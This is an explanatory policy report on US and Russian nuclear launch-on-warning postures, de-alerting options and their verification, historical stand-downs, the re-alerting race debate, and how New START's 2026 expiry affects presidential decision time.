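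Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, took a similar approach in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), a paper that covers both sides of the de-alerting dispute. He would keep launch on warning but make it "less attractive" by giving leaders workable choices after the warheads land.

### An order that the president can cancel

Winnefeld, the former NORAD commander, proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". On receiving a warning, the president could order a strike that submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles would carry out a few hours later. The president would cancel the strike if the alarm proved false, but the forces would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president. Winnefeld would keep the silo missiles and the option of launching them at once.

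Falcone and colleagues would abandon launch under attack and rely on this arrangement instead. They argue that it would also help deter an attacker who hoped to confuse the president into doing nothing by combining a real strike with false data. An attack could destroy missiles in their silos, but Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds survived a first strike.

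A delayed order shares a drawback with automated launch, because the strike goes ahead if everyone is confused or out of contact. Winnefeld replies that a disaster would require a false warning, an order to strike, and then the loss of either the president or the whole command system in peacetime. He considers the chance of that combination minuscule. It would be much more likely if one intruder caused all of it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that someone might fake an attack on several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications. They think the delay and the backup links would probably prevent a disaster. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt the idea, because it poses problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies.

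### How to make a missile slower to fire

De-alerting means physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a weapon. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, set out four levels.

| Change | Time to reverse it | How well the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop prompt-launch and massive-attack options from the war plans, and remove the missiles' targets | Many hours for the targets, many days for the procedures | Poorly |
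| Flip a safety switch in each silo, and leave certain electronic devices off the submarines' launch tubes | About a day for most of the force | Modestly |
| Take the warheads off the missiles and store them nearby | Days to weeks | Well |
| Move the warheads to depots on land | Weeks to months | Inspectors would have to account for every warhead |

Inspectors cannot verify a change to a war plan, because the plan is secret. The safety switch isolates a missile from outside launch signals, but someone has to be inside the silo to see the switch's position. It is easier to verify that warheads have been separated from their missiles. New START let inspectors pick a missile and count the warheads on it, and a de-alerting agreement could have used the same method to confirm that there were none.

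For the third level, Blair imagined 225 silos holding missiles without warheads and another 225 holding the warheads. Eleven submarines would each carry missiles in eleven tubes and warheads in eleven more. Together with some bomber weapons in storage, these would give the United States a reserve of about 500 warheads, spread too widely for an enemy to destroy easily.

Storing warheads in depots would be much more dangerous, because a side that hid a few weapons could use them to destroy the other side's whole stock. Blair would therefore move warheads to depots only after inspectors could track every one, all five long-established nuclear powers had joined, and they had agreed on rules for putting weapons back into service. Taking weapons further off alert is easier to verify, but a single undetected violation is also more dangerous.

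Governments have taken nuclear weapons off alert before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered US bombers to stand down and the navy to unload its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union announced similar steps about a week later. Britain has kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire since 1998. NATO lengthened the time its nuclear-capable aircraft would need to get ready from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002.

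Kristensen and McKinzie point out that officials had warned of instability beforehand, but no instability followed. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had written that reloading naval weapons as tensions rose might send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he carried out the order to unload them. The precedents are encouraging, but they are a weak test of the warning because no crisis has yet made the two sides race to reload those weapons.

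The 1994 agreement to aim missiles at the open ocean makes an accidental launch less deadly, but it doesn't give a president more time to decide, because crews can restore the real targets within minutes. The agreement is sometimes mistaken for de-alerting.

### The re-alerting race

The Pentagon's main objection is that putting de-alerted forces back on alert could make a crisis more dangerous. Ted Warner, an assistant defense secretary, told Congress in April 1999 that many de-alerting measures were impossible to verify. Those that could be verified, such as removing warheads, might "set off a dangerous chain of events" when a country reversed them. In a crisis, each side would see the other preparing its missiles, and whichever finished first might strike while the other was still vulnerable. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review gave the same reason for leaving the missiles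 on alert.

Kristensen and McKinzie call the fear of a re-alerting race a "straw man", because such a race could already happen. The United States and Russia both plan to send more submarines to sea, disperse mobile missiles and arm bombers in a crisis, and each would see much of what the other did. Kristensen and McKinzie would prefer a race that took three months to one that took three hours. Chambers and colleagues reply that de-alerting would bring nuclear weapons into a crisis earlier, when mistakes are most likely.

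The disagreement is about whether a country that put its missiles back on alert first could disarm its opponent. Kristensen and McKinzie imagine two countries with ten missiles each and ten warheads on every missile. If one side strikes first and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each enemy missile, the chance that at least one survives is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A surviving missile could destroy ten cities. They also modelled a surprise attack on the actual forces of 2012, with all of them off alert. About 37 warheads in Russian silos would probably have survived, enough to cause about 115 million casualties in American cities.

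The result for 2012 is more persuasive than the imaginary one. A leader would not be tempted in peacetime by a 60 percent chance of escaping retaliation after a first strike, but might be if sure the enemy was about to attack. The best answer to the Pentagon is that forces can be arranged so that neither side can win a race to prepare its missiles. Submarines hidden at sea are safe even if they need a day to prepare theirs, so Russia could not disarm the United States by finishing first.

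Russia is more exposed, because it keeps most of its mobile missiles in garrison and most of its submarines in port. The re-alerting objection therefore applies much more strongly to Russian forces than to American ones. Blair suggested that the United States begin alone, with steps that would not endanger its own forces, so that Russia would have less to fear and could follow. Chambers and colleagues doubt that this fear is strong, because Russian leaders who expected a surprise attack would presumably keep more of their mobile missiles in the field.

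As a first step, Kristensen and McKinzie proposed that the United States remove the warheads from two thirds of its Minuteman missiles and that Russia remove them from its SS-19s, an old type due for retirement. At 2012 levels, this would have left 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert while inspectors learned how to monitor the rest.

Chambers and colleagues also worry that crews would practise less if their missiles were off alert and might make mistakes when they returned to duty. Britain's experience suggests that crews can stay ready at several days' notice to fire. But British crews still go on patrol, so their experience is weaker evidence about officers whose missiles had no warheads for years.

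### Whether the option is worth its risk

Some critics would remove the silo missiles as well as the plan to launch them early. The disarmament group Global Zero (2018) published a plan by Blair that would retire the Minuteman over ten years, cancel its replacement and lengthen the time submarines need to launch from minutes to between 24 and 72 hours. The Simons Foundation's *An Alternative U.S. Nuclear Posture Review* lists the remaining force as five new submarines, a reserve of 40 bombers and 650 deployed warheads. Blair also wanted better command and communications.

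The case for this depends on submarines. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a 2012 Pentagon report to Congress, which found that even a much larger Russian force could not prevent devastating retaliation, mainly because of the submarines at sea. If so, the United States risks a mistaken launch to save weapons it does not need for a devastating retaliation.

Chambers and colleagues, who rate that risk much lower and value the option to launch on warning as a deterrent, also defend keeping the silos. They argue that without silos, an enemy might be able to destroy all American long-range nuclear forces by hitting a small set of targets, instead of the hundreds now spread over several thousand square miles. This is a reasonable argument for keeping silos, especially if someone learns to track submarines, but not for launching on warning, because the enemy must use warheads on a silo whether or not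 the missile inside has left.

Chambers and colleagues also want fast missiles for other purposes. A president might use them to answer a limited nuclear attack on an ally, or to destroy North Korean weapons before they could be fired. They consider a reply to limited nuclear use more likely than a massive Russian attack, though a president would usually have hours or days to respond.

Kristensen and McKinzie regard such plans as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. They think only people who want nuclear weapons to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, as well as to deter an attack, need to be able to launch quickly. They doubt that either large nuclear power would back down once the other had started using nuclear weapons.

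A government could drop launch on warning from its war plans and still keep the missiles ready for these other uses. That would preserve much of what Chambers and colleagues value, but they object that adversaries would probably learn of a secret change and that a public change would immediately end the deterrent benefit.

Officials also point out that a president is always free to wait. Falcone and colleagues reply that having the option to launch on warning still puts pressure on the president, because declining to use it also has consequences. General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, came to a similar view after retiring. In 2015, the Global Zero commission he led called for an urgent agreement with Russia to end launch on warning.

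Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that a land-based missile gives the president "the most time to consider options because it is prompt". This is correct if the president intends to launch before impact, because a faster launch leaves more of the half hour for the decision, but a president who intends to ride out the attack does not have that deadline.

### Why Bush and Obama kept the posture

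George W. Bush criticized quick launch as a candidate, but his administration mostly reduced the number of weapons. Its 2001 review moved many warheads into a reserve, and returning them to service would take weeks, months or even years. When a reporter asked whether this was de-alerting, J. D. Crouch, an assistant defense secretary, said no, because the term usually meant taking weapons off alert once the government had decided to retire them. A study that year at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, also supported reductions. It found no de-alerting measure that met its tests for stability, but predicted that retiring weapons would itself reduce the need for high alert.

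Barack Obama promised as a candidate to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert". The promise appeared on the White House website in early 2009 and disappeared within months. His 2010 Nuclear Posture Review then accepted the argument that countries might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Kristensen and McKinzie report, citing a former official, that a paper by two analysts at the defence contractor SAIC helped shape the Joint Chiefs' position. The analysts wrote that de-alerting was possible in theory but difficult and expensive, and that relations with Russia were not yet good enough.

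By 2011, Obama's officials preferred to speak of "maximizing presidential decision time", according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011). The post strongly favored dismantling warheads over de-alerting them. The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy of the United States* (2013) announced new guidance, but the missiles stayed on alert.

Neither president could do much about Russia's missiles without Russia's cooperation, and Kristensen and McKinzie knew of no Russian interest in lower alert levels. They describe a circular situation in which each country keeps its forces on alert because the other does. If the alert forces help keep relations bad, waiting for better relations may mean waiting indefinitely. But the advisers who warned Obama about Russia's intentions had a reasonable concern, and events since 2014 have strengthened it.

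### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that the two countries could then add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

The effect on decision time depends on where the extra warheads go. A Minuteman with a single warhead is a poor target, because an attacker would probably use two warheads to destroy it. If the Air Force put three warheads on each missile, those two warheads would destroy three, and a president would have more reason to launch before the attack arrived. Putting more warheads on submarines would not add to the pressure on Washington to launch early, but it might add to the pressure on Moscow, because those warheads could threaten Russian silos. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat,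 makes the problem worse because it is built to carry ten or more warheads in one silo.

The United States is also committed to silos for decades, with the Sentinel due to replace the Minuteman as its land-based missile. China has filled many new silos while building the warning system it would need to launch those missiles on warning, and Dumbacher expects it to have about a thousand warheads by 2030. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie argued that Russia might follow an American stand-down, partly because China was not thought to keep nuclear forces on alert. Russian planners can now rely much less on China keeping its forces off alert.

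The end of New START also makes de-alerting harder to verify. The treaty's on-site inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, so any agreement to separate warheads from missiles would first have to return inspectors to the bases. Dumbacher thinks changes to American retaliation policy are unlikely, and sees better prospects for limits on a president's power to strike first. The United States could improve its exercises and make its communications more resilient without an agreement with Russia or China. A president could also remove launch on warning from the American war plan without one, though Moscow could not confirm the change.
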